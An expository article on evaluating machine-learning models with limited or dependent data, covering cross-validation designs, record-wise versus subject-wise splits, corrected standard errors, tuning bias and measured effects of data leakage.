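# Evaluating AI systems on limited data with dependent train and test splits

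## What does a test score estimate, and what does it assume?

Evaluating a machine-learning system means measuring its performance on cases whose right answers the evaluator already has, in order to predict its performance on future cases. The cases may be medical recordings, faults in a program or questions put to a language model. The prediction holds only if the test cases are related to the training data in the same way as the future cases will be. This condition is fairly easy to meet with many cases, each from a different source. It is harder to meet with small datasets, partly because people tend to enlarge them by taking more cases from the same sources, such as ten recordings of each patient or fifty questions from one template.

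### Training, validation and test data

An algorithm trains a model by adjusting its parameters until its outputs fit the answers in the *training data*. Developers use *validation data* to choose among versions of the model, for instance by deciding when to stop training. They use *test data* only to score the version they choose. In *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical researchers, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) insist that data used to make any choice are development data, whatever they are called. To show why, they suppose that 50 candidate models all have a true accuracy of 86% and that a developer scores each on 200 cases. If the scores vary independently, the highest will average 91.2% through luck alone.

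The simplest design is the single *holdout*. The evaluator sets aside part of the data, trains the model on the rest and scores it once on the held-out part. With 200 cases and a fifth held out, the score is computed from only 40 cases, and a different draw of 40 could easily change it by several points.

*Cross-validation* uses the data more fully. In the k-fold form the evaluator divides the n cases into k parts, called folds, and trains k models, each on all the folds but one. Each model then predicts the fold it did not train on. If $e_i$ is the error on case i, the estimate is the plain average

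$$\widehat{\mathrm{Err}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i .$$

In k-fold cross-validation, every case serves once as a test case. The score is an average over k models, none of which is the one finally put into use, so its *estimand*, the quantity it is meant to estimate, is not obvious. For least-squares linear regression, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) proved in *Cross-validation* that the score is closer to the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population than to the error of the particular model at hand. A cross-validation score is therefore best read as an estimate of how well a training procedure works when applied to datasets of a certain size.

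Any score also depends on which test cases happened to turn up. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. For an accuracy p on n independent cases it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

so a score of 80% on 40 cases has a standard error of about 6 points. A 95% *confidence interval* runs roughly two standard errors either side of the score, here from 68% to 92%. Intervals built in this way should contain the true value 95% of the time.

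The same method can fail for cross-validation even when the cases are independent. Each case is used for both training and testing, so the errors in different folds are correlated and the usual formula underestimates the standard error. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 cases and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

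*Leakage is* information that reaches a model in training or testing but that the model would not have in the use the score should predict. For example, a treatment code that a clerk enters after the diagnosis leaks the diagnosis. Scaling the data with an average computed before the split is a less visible form of leakage, because the test cases affect the scaled values from which the model learns. There is no fixed list of forbidden variables, as Baygin and colleagues point out, because what counts as leakage depends on when and for whom the model will make its predictions.

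### Why a random split usually works

Two observations are *independent* if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. They are *independent and identically distributed* (iid) if they also come from the same distribution. Much of the theory needs only a weaker property, *exchangeability*, which means that the same observations would be equally probable in any order. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are exchangeable but not independent. Before the deal, every position is equally likely to hold an ace, but an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely.

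Suppose a laboratory takes one blood sample from each of 5,000 randomly chosen people and plans to use its model on more people chosen the same way. If it holds out a random fifth of the sample, chance alone determines who is in the sample and who is held out. The held-out people are therefore equivalent to future people for testing the model, so a random split is enough.

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), which describes a software package for detecting leakage, states the requirement as exchangeability "with respect to the resampling design". The same dataset can therefore meet the requirement under one way of splitting and fail it under another.

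### New recordings or new patients?

A dataset might contain 200 recordings, ten from each of 20 patients. Half the patients have a disease, and a classifier must decide from a single recording whether the patient has it.

If an evaluator holds out 40 recordings at random, the test set will contain, on average, two of each patient's recordings, and the training set will contain the other eight. Every patient will almost certainly appear in training, so the score estimates accuracy on *new recordings of known patients*. If the evaluator instead holds out all the recordings from four patients, there are still 160 recordings for training and 40 for testing, but the score estimates accuracy on *new patients*. Health researchers call these designs record-wise and subject-wise splitting, the terms that *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and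 Evaluation* uses for medical records.

The two scores can differ widely, as *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) shows with an invented example. Four people each walk at their own constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a classifier gets about half of the people right when they are absent from training. If each person contributes ten records and the records are split at random, accuracy rises to 100%, because the classifier can identify each person by speed and return the diagnosis in their training records. For example, a test record of 0.4 matches nine training records at 0.4, all labelled healthy.

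The 100% is worthless for a clinic that will see new patients, but a device that follows the same people may legitimately learn each wearer's habits. Saeb and colleagues draw the general rule that test data should relate to the training data in the same way as the data in the intended use. The data should be split by patient if the model will be used on new patients, by hospital if it will be used at a new hospital, and by time if it will be used on later recordings of the same patient. A random split is wrong in the last case because it lets the model train on recordings made after the ones it has to predict.

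Max Little, one of the paper's reviewers, objected to this rule in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), a published exchange between the paper's reviewers and authors. He argues that clustering by patient does not by itself make observations dependent. Each recording might be an independent draw from a mixture of patients, in which case a random split meets the iid assumption. Removing a whole patient would then break the assumption, because the training and test sets would follow different distributions. Little shows a medical dataset in which one feature is distributed differently in the training and test sets whichever patient is left out. He adds that a model trained without part of the pattern will underfit, so the lower score from a split by patient could be too pessimistic.

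Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, draws a distinction that probably resolves the disagreement. The error on known patients is an expectation conditional on the patient, whereas the error on new patients is a marginal expectation, averaged over patients as well, so the two are different estimands. Little's mixture describes future recordings from the same patients, and he is right about that case. If future recordings come from new patients, each patient will bring the mismatch he measured, and a score should include it. The original authors reply similarly that, if recruitment is random, a person absent from the training data is for practical purposes like anyone else in the population.

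Later work also finds that correlation between training and test data biases a cross-validation score only when it differs from the correlation between the training data and the data the model will predict in use. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, give a criterion for when ordinary cross-validation remains suitable despite correlations, and a correction for the bias when it does not. The follow-up, *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (2025), finds the correction particularly relevant where random effects, such as differences between individual patients, are distributed differently in the training data and in the data to be predicted.

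Evaluators of language models face a similar choice of estimand. In a 2026 publication, NIST, the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. ExecutiveGov summarises the first as accuracy on a fixed set of questions and the second as accuracy on a broader population of similar questions. A developer who reports 80% on 200 questions may mean either, but only generalized accuracy covers questions that nobody has written yet.

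### Where dependence comes from

The most familiar source of dependence is a shared *group*, such as a patient, a question template or a code repository. Groups can nest, as when recordings belong to patients and patients to hospitals. Nearness in *time or space* also creates dependence, even without a group label. Two recordings taken a minute apart share the patient's posture and the sensor's position, and neighbouring fields share their soil. *Near-duplicates*, such as overlapping windows cut from one signal or rotated copies of one photograph, are the extreme case because they can put almost the same item on both sides of a split.

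The source of dependence between training and test data that is hardest to detect lies outside the dataset. A language model may have read the test questions on the web before anyone split the benchmark, and splitting it differently will not undo that. For this reason, NIST announced an evaluation programme in July 2026 that withholds its test data from developers, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

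A flaw in how the data were assembled can also affect every patient. Little and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which the healthy participants are all younger than the ill ones. A classifier can then score well by detecting age, and splitting the data by patient will not reveal this, because the held-out patients have the same age difference.

Recognition of individuals, at least, can be checked directly with a permutation test, which compares the real score with scores on shuffled labels. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) uses such tests to examine both sides of the dispute over splitting. In the running example, one would randomly reassign the 20 diagnoses among the patients, giving all ten of a patient's recordings the same diagnosis. The labels no longer track disease, so if accuracy under a random split stays well above chance, the classifier must be recognising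 patients.

### Bias and false precision

Dependence can cause two problems that need separate corrections. Dependence between training and test data biases the score, usually upwards. Dependence among the test results doesn't bias the score, but it makes the score look more precise than it is, because ten results from one patient may provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose that cross-validation on the 200 recordings gives 95% under a random split and 70% under a split by patient. (The figures are invented; a later section takes up measured gaps.) Suppose also that a patient's ten results always come out alike, all right or all wrong, so that there are really 20 independent results. Leaving aside the overlap between folds, the 95% intervals for the four combinations are roughly these:

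| | Interval treats 200 recordings as independent | Interval treats 20 patients as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 95% ± 3 points | 95% ± 10 points |
| Split by patient | 70% ± 6 points | 70% ± 20 points |

If an evaluator keeps the random split and corrects only the interval, the margin grows from ± 3 to ± 10 points. The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, but the estimate is still wrong for new patients, since even the interval's lower end, 85%, is well above 70%. Correcting only the split gives the right estimand and an interval from 64% to 76%, which looks like solid evidence that the classifier works. Correcting both gives an interval from 50% to 90%, which includes the 50% accuracy that guessing would achieve.

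Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits does not help with either fault. It will give nearly the same 95% each time, which is easy to mistake for reliability. Recording the same 20 patients another hundred times would not help much either. The naive interval would shrink almost to zero width, but there would still be only 20 patients.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision as the dependent ones. In the running example, it is between 20 and 200 if the patients are unrelated, and it could fall below 20 if they came from only a few hospitals. The exact value depends on how similar the *results* within each patient are. The formula for this relationship, the design effect, is given in a later section. Baygin and colleagues advise counting people, so for a claim about new subjects, 600 short stretches of brain recording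 from 30 people count as 30 independent units.

That rule is safe when nobody knows how alike the results are, but it can be too strict. In the tutorial's constructed example, with 20 stretches from each of the 30 people, accuracy on new subjects is 71%, and the accuracies of individual subjects have a standard deviation of 10.9 points. The standard error is 2.0 points if one counts people and 1.9 if one counts stretches, so the 600 results provide about as much evidence as 500 independent ones. In the same example, a random split scores 97%, which is 26 points too high, while counting stretches instead of people makes the standard error only about 0.1 points too small.

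## How should a small dataset be divided for training and testing?

Suppose a team has 100 labelled examples, each from a different source, and wants a classifier for more cases of the same kind. A random split is valid here, so the only problem is the shortage of data. Models usually improve with more training examples, so if the team holds out half of its data for testing, the score will tend to underestimate how well a model trained on all 100 would perform. If it holds out only ten examples, the tested model will be nearly as good as the final one, but the score will depend heavily on which ten they are.

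### Holdout, folds or leave-one-out?

To illustrate this tradeoff, suppose that a classifier trained on n examples has an error rate of 0.15 + 5/n. Bates and colleagues assume a curve of this shape when they correct for training-set size, but these constants are invented. The model trained on all 100 examples then has an error rate of 20%.

The table compares the main designs. *Leave-one-out* cross-validation has as many folds as examples, so each model is tested on a single example. In *repeated* cross-validation, the evaluator redraws the folds several times and averages the results.

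| Design | Training examples per fit | Fits | Pessimism (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, 50 tested | 50 | 1 | 5.0 | about 6 |
| Holdout, 20 tested | 80 | 1 | 1.3 | about 9 |
| 5-fold | 80 | 5 | 1.3 | 4 or more |
| 10-fold | 90 | 10 | 0.6 | 4 or more |
| 10-fold, repeated 10 times | 90 | 100 | 0.6 | slightly less than one run |
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 100 | under 0.1 | 4 or more |

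With only 100 examples, cross-validation does better than a holdout because it uses every example for testing. Bates and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where they fitted logistic regressions with 20 features to 100 cases. The true error averaged 28.7%. Ten-fold cross-validation estimated it at 30.4%, while an 80/20 holdout estimated it at 33.3% and gave an interval more than twice as wide.

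The choice between five and ten folds matters less. In the invented example, it changes the pessimism by 0.7 points, which is small beside a standard error of at least 4. Baygin and colleagues suggest starting with either number, and Bates and colleagues found that the number of folds had little effect on their intervals. If each fit takes hours, a team may only have time for five folds.

Leave-one-out nearly removes the pessimism from training on less data, but it makes the models strongly dependent on one another. With 100 examples, any two models share 98 of their 99 training examples. Leave-one-out can also be badly inaccurate. For a classifier that ignores its input and always predicts the more common class in its training data, it reports an accuracy of 0% on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, although the true accuracy is 50%. Leaving out a positive example makes negatives the majority,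 50 to 49, so the classifier wrongly predicts "negative", and the reverse happens when a negative example is left out.

Repeating cross-validation makes the score depend less on how the folds happen to be drawn, but people often misread the result. In a constructed example with 120 cases, Baygin and colleagues repeat 5-fold cross-validation 20 times and get a mean accuracy of 88.3%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points between runs. Even if the 120 test results were independent, the standard error would be 2.9 points. The spread between runs measures how much the score depends on the division into folds, but not how much it would change with another 120 cases, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

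Only 20 of the 120 cases are positive, so a random 15% holdout contains about three positives. Missing one more of them would lower the measured detection rate by 33 points. *Stratified* folds have nearly equal class proportions, which keeps any fold from having almost no positives, but the dataset still has only 20 positives in total.

### Why fold scores are not independent

The "4 or more" in the table comes from treating the 100 test results as independent, which they are not. The same model scores all the cases in a fold, so a poor model worsens the results for all of them. Models from different folds also share most of their training data (80 of 90 examples in the 10-fold design).

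Let $a_1$ be the variance of a single case's error, $a_2$ the covariance between two errors in the same fold and $a_3$ the covariance between two errors in different folds. With n cases in folds of m cases each, the variance of the average error is

$$\mathrm{var}(\bar e)=\frac{a_1+(m-1)\,a_2+(n-m)\,a_3}{n} .$$

For 100 cases in ten folds, the variance is $0.01a_1+0.09a_2+0.90a_3$. The usual formula keeps only the $a_1$ term and omits the covariances, $a_2$ and $a_3$. These are typically positive, and there are so many pairs of cases that even tiny covariances matter. If every pair of errors had a correlation of just 0.01, the variance would almost double, and the standard error at 80% accuracy would rise from 4.0 to 5.6 points. In the 90-case simulation from the previous section, the usual formula underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65.

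Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula applied to the results of one cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution of the data. Estimating the covariances from the fold results and adding them in therefore does not work in general.

Formulas built from products of errors leave an unknown term, $\mu^2$, in the variance estimate, where $\mu$ is the expected error. The average squared error has expectation $a_1+\mu^2$. The average product of two errors has expectation $a_2+\mu^2$ within a fold and $a_3+\mu^2$ across folds. The three weights in the variance formula add up to 1, so applying them to these averages gives, in expectation, the variance plus $\mu^2$. Subtracting $\bar e^2$ in place of $\mu^2$ does not solve the problem, because $\bar e^2$ exceeds $\mu^2$ on average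 by exactly the variance being estimated.

The theorem leaves two ways forward. An evaluator can make an assumption about the correlation, or can run something more than a single cross-validation.

### A correction for comparing two algorithms

Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, make an assumption. They consider an evaluator who draws J random splits, trains on $n_1$ examples and tests on $n_2$ each time, and finds a standard deviation S among the J scores. The usual standard error of the mean is $S/\sqrt{J}$. Their replacement is

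$$\mathrm{SE}=S\sqrt{\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_2}{n_1}} .$$

If the scores from two splits have correlation $r$, the correct factor under the root is $1/J + r/(1-r)$. Since $r is unknown, Nadeau and Bengio substitute the test fraction, $n_2/(n_1+n_2)$, which turns $r/(1-r)$ into $n_2/n_1$. The test fraction would equal the true correlation if a model's error on a case depended on the case and the size of the training set, but not on which examples were in the training set. In practice, the correction may be too large or too small.

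Suppose the team compares algorithms A and B on ten random 90/10 splits. A gets one more test case right than B in four of the splits, a lead of 10 percentage points each time, and ties with B in the other six. The mean lead is 4 points, and the sample standard deviation of the leads, S, is 5.16 points.

The usual standard error is 5.16/√10 = 1.63 points. With nine degrees of freedom, the 95% interval is 4 ± 3.7, or 0.3 to 7.7, so A appears to be better. The corrected standard error is 5.16 × √(0.1 + 0.111) = 2.37 points, which widens the interval to 4 ± 5.4, or −1.4 to 9.4, so it is no longer clear which algorithm is better.

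If the team drew 100 splits and saw the same proportions, the usual interval would shrink to between 3.0 and 5.0, while the corrected interval would run from 0.6 to 7.4. The extra splits remove some noise, but $n_2/n_1$ stays at 0.111 however many the team draws, so the standard error cannot fall below a third of S.

To test the correction, Nadeau and Bengio drew 300 examples from a letter-recognition dataset of 20,000 and repeated this 500 times. They ran tests that should reject a true hypothesis 10% of the time. The uncorrected test rejected it far more often, while the corrected test's rejection rate stayed close to 10% or slightly below. Using more than 15 splits only slightly improved the corrected test's ability to detect real differences.

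### Whose error does cross-validation estimate?

A developer with a finished model wants to know that model's error. Bates and colleagues proved that in least-squares regression, cross-validation comes closer to the average error of models trained on other samples than to the error of the developer's own model. The reason is that if the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, then for a given set of inputs the fitted coefficients are independent of the *residuals*, the differences between the fitted values and the recorded answers.

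The true error of the fitted model depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation score can be computed from the residuals alone. Once the inputs are fixed, the score therefore carries no information about whether this particular fit was lucky or unlucky. Bates and colleagues imagine two datasets with the same inputs but independent noise in the answers. Cross-validation on the second dataset would estimate the error of the model fitted to the first just as well as cross-validation on the first.

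The exact result requires least squares without regularisation (a penalty that keeps coefficients small). The score was weakly correlated with the fitted model's error in the paper's logistic regressions and when regularisation was used. The distinction matters less when there are many examples per feature, because all the fitted models become similar, but it can still matter with 100 examples.

A holdout score has the same limitation if the team then retrains on all the data, as many do. If the team keeps the model trained on 80 examples, the score on the 20 held-out cases measures that model directly. However, the model is slightly worse than one trained on all the data, and the score has a standard error of about 9 points.

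### How to estimate the missing variance

Bates and colleagues get around the theorem by running many more cross-validations, in effect checking how well cross-validation on part of the data predicts the error on the rest. With 100 examples and ten folds, their procedure works as follows.

1. Shuffle the examples into ten folds of ten and set one fold aside.
2. Run 9-fold cross-validation on the other 90 examples and record the average error.
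3. Train one model on all 90 and record its average error on the ten examples set aside.
4. Square the difference between the two averages. Call this a.
5. Divide the variance of the ten individual errors from step 3 by ten. Call this b.
6. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, then reshuffle and start again. The authors use 200 shuffles.
7. Subtract the average b from the average a.

The two averages in step 4 differ partly because cross-validation misestimates the model's true error, and partly because ten cases give only a rough measurement of that error. Those ten cases were not used in training, so the ordinary formula for independent results is valid for them, and b estimates the noise they contribute. Subtracting b leaves the mean squared error of cross-validation.

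For example, suppose that *a* averages 0.0190 and *b* averages 0.0160. The authors multiply the difference, 0.0030, by 9/10 to allow for having 100 examples rather than 90. This gives 0.0027, and its square root is a standard error of 5.2 points. The naive standard error at 80% accuracy is 4.0 points, so the 90% interval widens from ± 6.6 to ± 8.5 points. The authors also limit the standard error to between the naive value and √10 times it, to exclude implausible answers.

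The centre of the interval needs adjusting too, because the models in step 2 train on only 80 examples. The procedure also trains models on 90 examples, so the authors can estimate how much error the missing examples cause. They multiply the gap between the nested and ordinary cross-validation estimates by 1.8 and subtract the result from the nested estimate.

The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the error of the model fitted to the full sample in several of the tests by Bates and colleagues. A correct method would miss 10% of the time. For the last two rows, the authors drew small samples from real data and used the remaining records to measure the true error.

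| Data | Naive 10-fold | Nested procedure | 80/20 holdout, then refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated classes, 100 cases, 20 features | 14% | 5% | 20% |
| Simulated classes, 90 cases, 1,000 correlated features | 30% | 13% | 19% |
| Simulated numerical outcome, 100 cases, 500 features | 27% | 5% | 15% |
| Crime rates of 100 US communities | 17% | 9% | 25% |
| Crop type, 100 radar and optical records | 12% | 9% | 19% |

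The naive intervals do worst where features far outnumber cases. The nested intervals have miss rates much closer to 10%, though with only 50 communities they still missed 14% of the time. The holdout also does badly on the real data because it bases its interval on just 20 cases. The next section reports a much larger check of interval coverage, on 2,047 datasets.

*Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation* (Sun and Tibshirani, 2022) extended the procedure to models of survival time. Its basic simulations used 100 cases with either 10 or 150 features. Nested intervals again reached roughly the intended coverage, while naive ones fell short, especially when features outnumbered cases. Robert Tibshirani is an author of both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

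The method's main drawback is that it requires about 1,000 times as many model fits as ordinary cross-validation, according to Bates and colleagues. The fits took ten seconds on a personal computer for their 90-case regression, but would be infeasible for a large neural network.

### How choosing the best setting inflates a score

Everything so far assumes that the team chose its algorithm and settings in advance. Usually the team tries many combinations and keeps the one with the highest cross-validation score, and it may be tempted to report that score.

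In the previous section, the best of 50 equally good models scored too high by luck. The size of this error depends on the number of settings compared and the number of test cases. The table gives the average highest score, calculated from the binomial distribution, when every setting has a true accuracy of 80% and the scores vary independently.

| Settings tried | Best score on 20 cases | Best score on 100 cases |
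|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 93% | 86% |
| 50 | 97% | 89% |
| 100 | 98% | 89% |

With 100 cases, the best of 50 settings appears to be almost 9 points better than it is. With 1,000 cases, the inflation would be about 3 points. In practice, different settings usually produce many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If the scores of any two settings had a correlation of 0.75, the inflation with 100 cases would fall by about half, to about 4 points, which is still as large as many reported improvements.

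Choosing features on the full dataset can distort test results far more, because there may be thousands of features to choose from. Baygin and colleagues construct a case with 60 records, 10,000 features of random noise and random labels. If the analyst picks the features that best match the labels before dividing the data into folds, cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Picking the features separately within each training set lowers this to 51.7%, about the same as guessing.

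The usual remedy is also called *nested cross-validation*, but it predates the procedure of Bates and colleagues and serves a different purpose. For each outer fold, the evaluator sets that fold aside, runs cross-validation on the remaining data to choose a setting, retrains with that setting and scores the result on the outer fold. Because the outer fold isn't used to choose the setting, any luck that helped that setting win doesn't inflate its score. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, this takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1) = 505 fits.

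Different outer folds may select different settings. This is acceptable because the score measures the whole procedure of tuning and then training. To get a model for use, the team repeats the same tuning on all 100 examples.

The older method removes the bias from tuning but does not provide a valid standard error. The procedure of Bates and colleagues estimates the standard error but involves no tuning. A team that tunes its model and also wants a confidence interval can combine the two methods, if it has enough compute, by treating tuning as part of the training algorithm and repeating it in every fit.

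Neither method helps if the team changes its approach after seeing the final score and runs everything again, because the outer folds then also influence the choice of approach. A later section covers repeated use of the same test data.

### What to do with 100 examples

For most teams with 100 independent examples, the best default is stratified 5- or 10-fold cross-validation, repeated perhaps ten times, with scaling, feature selection and tuning all done inside the training folds. Writing down a short list of settings beforehand helps, because a long search on so few examples mostly finds settings that score well by chance. The team should then train the model it will use on all 100 examples. An 80/20 holdout makes sense mainly when the team can run only one fit or must evaluate one particular trained model.

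If fitting the model takes little compute, the team should calculate its interval with the procedure of Bates and colleagues. Otherwise, it should at least say that the ordinary interval is probably too narrow. Widening the interval by half would have been roughly enough in several of the simulations above, but no fixed factor is safe in general. For comparing two algorithms, about 15 random splits with the Nadeau and Bengio correction take little more compute than ordinary cross-validation.

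With the figures from the worked example, the team could claim that its training procedure, given about 100 examples from this population, reaches roughly 80% accuracy on new cases from the same population, with a 90% interval from 71% to 89%. It could not claim that the model it is about to release has an accuracy of 80% to within a few points, or that it beats a rival that scored 77%. To measure the released model's accuracy, the team would need cases it had not used for training or tuning. About 250 such cases would be enough to estimate an accuracy near 80% to within 5 points.

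## How much do related training and test data inflate a score?

In the patient example, a random split scored a made-up 25 points higher than a split by patient. Measured gaps range from zero to all of a model's apparent skill. Researchers often express them as differences in *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots true alarms against false ones. The AUC equals the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so an inflation of 0.04 means the model appears to order four more of every hundred such pairs correctly than it really does.

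### Leaks in ordinary tables

One independent researcher deliberately put leaks into 2,047 public datasets. Each dataset is a table with a yes-or-no outcome, and the median table has about 1,900 rows and 18 columns. The researcher ran a correct procedure and a leaky one on every dataset and took the difference in AUC, so each dataset served as its own control. The leaks fall into four classes.

| Class | What the leaky procedure did | Average change in AUC |
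|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Scaled, encoded or compressed the features using test rows as well | −0.007 to +0.001 |
| Selection | Kept whichever of ten configurations scored best on the test data | +0.040 |
| Memorisation | Trained on copies of test rows, at a duplication rate of 10% | +0.013 to +0.026 in models that memorise easily |
| Boundary | Split time-ordered rows at random | +0.023, on 14 datasets |

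Estimation leakage barely inflates the score here because removing a fifth of 1,900 rows hardly changes their average. The exception is target encoding, which replaces each category with the average outcome of its members. If the test rows contribute to that average, their outcomes leak too, and the AUC rises by 0.021.

Some of the 0.040 gain from selection is the real benefit of choosing a better model, because the clean procedure picked one configuration at random. To estimate how much was luck, the researcher also measured the gain from keeping the best of ten random seeds, assuming that no seed is truly better than another. By this estimate, luck accounts for about 90% of the selection gain at 1,900 rows but only about 10% at 10,000. The seed effect is uncertain, since it was 0.045 in one experiment and 0.016 for random forests in another.

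The researcher also used the same datasets for a large check of interval coverage. He or she set aside half the rows of each dataset, ran 5-fold cross-validation on the other half and built the usual 95% interval from the spread of the five fold scores. The interval contained the score on the set-aside half only 55% of the time, in small and large datasets alike. The Nadeau and Bengio correction raised this to about 76%. Using the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by √5 instead raised it to about 87%.

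The 55% figure probably overstates the effect of correlated folds. The score on the set-aside half has roughly as much sampling error as the cross-validation score, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small for only five folds. So even with independent folds, these intervals would contain the set-aside score only about 76% of the time. Correlated folds could explain only the further drop from 76% to 55%.

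### What random folds cannot show

Comparing clean and leaky procedures on random folds reveals the first three classes of leakage, but it cannot reveal boundary leakage. If neighbouring rows are related, random folds put some of them in training and others in testing under both procedures. This raises both scores equally, so the difference between them stays at zero. The leak doesn't cause scores to vary between folds either, because every fold has the same advantage. It shows up only when these scores are compared with scores from a different kind of split, which later sections explain how to build.

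For data ordered in time, the researcher compared random folds with walk-forward evaluation, which repeatedly trains on the past and tests on the period that follows. A direct comparison would exaggerate the leak, because the first walk-forward models train on very little data. The control therefore shuffles the rows but keeps the walk-forward training and test sizes, so any remaining gap is due to the order of the rows.

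Of 1,853 datasets searched, 129 had a column whose name suggested time. The name was misleading in 23 of these, as with hours worked per week.

| Data | Datasets | Average inflation (AUC) | Datasets with inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real timestamps, not financial | 14 | +0.023 | 57% |
| Currency prices | 92 | −0.006 | 42% |
| Misleading column names | 23 | +0.002 | not reported |

The currency data served as a negative control. If past prices are almost useless for predicting future ones, shuffling should make no difference, and it made very little. This is some evidence that the method does not create a gap where none exists. It doesn't show that the method would detect a real gap, because a model that can only guess will score about 0.5 however the data are split.

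The average inflation of 0.023 is a poor guide to any particular dataset. Only eight of the 14 datasets showed any inflation. For credit-card fraud data, inflation was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on all 284,000. It was about 0.03 for both electricity prices and a drug directory. The evidence on groups is even thinner, coming from one dataset of clicks on advertisements, where random folds scored 0.01 higher than folds that kept each advertisement's rows together. Most public benchmarks no longer have the columns needed to group rows by patient or customer.

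The finding that selection matters most applies to data like the corpus, which consists mostly of tidy academic tables whose rows are at least nominally iid. The experiments did not include neural networks. The experiments appear in a preprint by a single author, who designed the leaks, collected the data and has not yet released the raw results. If a table contains hidden groups, its "clean" scores are already inflated, so the measured differences are probably too small.

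### Lines of code that begin together

A much larger boundary effect appears in software. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (Gurov, 2026) follows 32.5 million lines in 120 code repositories. Programmers add these lines in *commits*, which are sets of changes saved together. One of Gurov's models estimates how soon a line will be removed, either with its whole file or in a cut of more than 20 lines. He scores the model by *concordance*, a measure similar to the AUC that gives the share of pairs of lines the model puts in the right order of survival.

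| How training and test lines are separated | Concordance |
|---|---|
| By file | 0.83 |
| By deletion, keeping lines that disappear together on one side | 0.77 |
| By the commit that added them, or by directory | about 0.75 |
| Forward in time | 0.72 |

The model uses only facts known when a line is written, so the problem isn't information from the future, the usual explanation in such cases. Instead, training and test lines share outcomes. Gurov first suspected mass deletions, which was reasonable because the 100 largest deletions in one test period accounted for 44% of the lines deleted within a year. If a model trains on half the lines of a feature that is later deleted, it can learn what the other half look like.

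Keeping lines that were deleted together on the same side of the split lowers concordance to 0.77. Splitting by the commit that added the lines lowers it slightly further, even though lines deleted together can still end up on opposite sides. Gurov concludes that being added together matters most. Lines added in one commit have the same author, purpose and surroundings, and a split by file puts them on both sides. The effects of being added together and being deleted together are hard to separate completely, because about two thirds of the lines that were added together and later deleted were also deleted together.

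Even 0.72 overstates the model's performance. It comes from the same half-year as the other splits, and it was the highest forward score across five starting dates, the lowest being 0.55. Ranking lines only against others in the same project didn't remove the leak, since the file split still scored 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the forward split. Scores for predicting small local edits fell by only about 0.06, perhaps because such edits rarely affect hundreds of lines at once.

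### Why the effects differ so much

In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) varied both the type of leak and the number of participants. They predicted age, reasoning scores and attention problems from the pattern of connections in brain scans, using four datasets of children and young people. The table gives the results for one dataset, with 424 to 605 participants. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

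| | Age | Reasoning | Attention problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean score | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Features selected on all the data | +0.03 | +0.17 | +0.47 |
| 20% of participants duplicated | +0.04 | +0.14 | +0.28 |
| Relatives on both sides of the split | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Covariates removed using all the data | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.06 |

The last row covers subtracting the effect of variables such as sex before training. Doing this on all the data at once *lowered* the score, so a leak does not always inflate a score.

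One reason for the differences is how strongly the training and test data depend on each other. A duplicate participant is identical to the original, while relatives are only somewhat alike. Also, 471 of the 605 participants had no relative in the study. When Rosenblatt and colleagues restricted another dataset to 563 pairs of twins, splitting pairs between training and test data raised the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.02 for the other two outcomes.

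Related training and test data inflate a score only when the model can recognise the group from its features and the group's members share something about the outcome. *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (2026) tests these conditions separately and together in simulated surveys. Random folds produced little or no inflation when only the features or only the outcomes were clustered. When both were clustered, inflation grew with the intraclass correlation, here the share of variance in the underlying risk that lies between clusters. Inflation passed 0.01 AUC at an intraclass correlation of about 0.2 to 0.4 and was largest for random forests.

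Brain recordings can meet both conditions almost perfectly. In a depression dataset analysed in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.9996 when segments of the same person's recording appeared in both the training and test data, and 0.939 when they did not. The researchers then trained a model only to recognise individuals and looked up the diagnosis of each person it identified. This method separated people with depression from healthy people perfectly.

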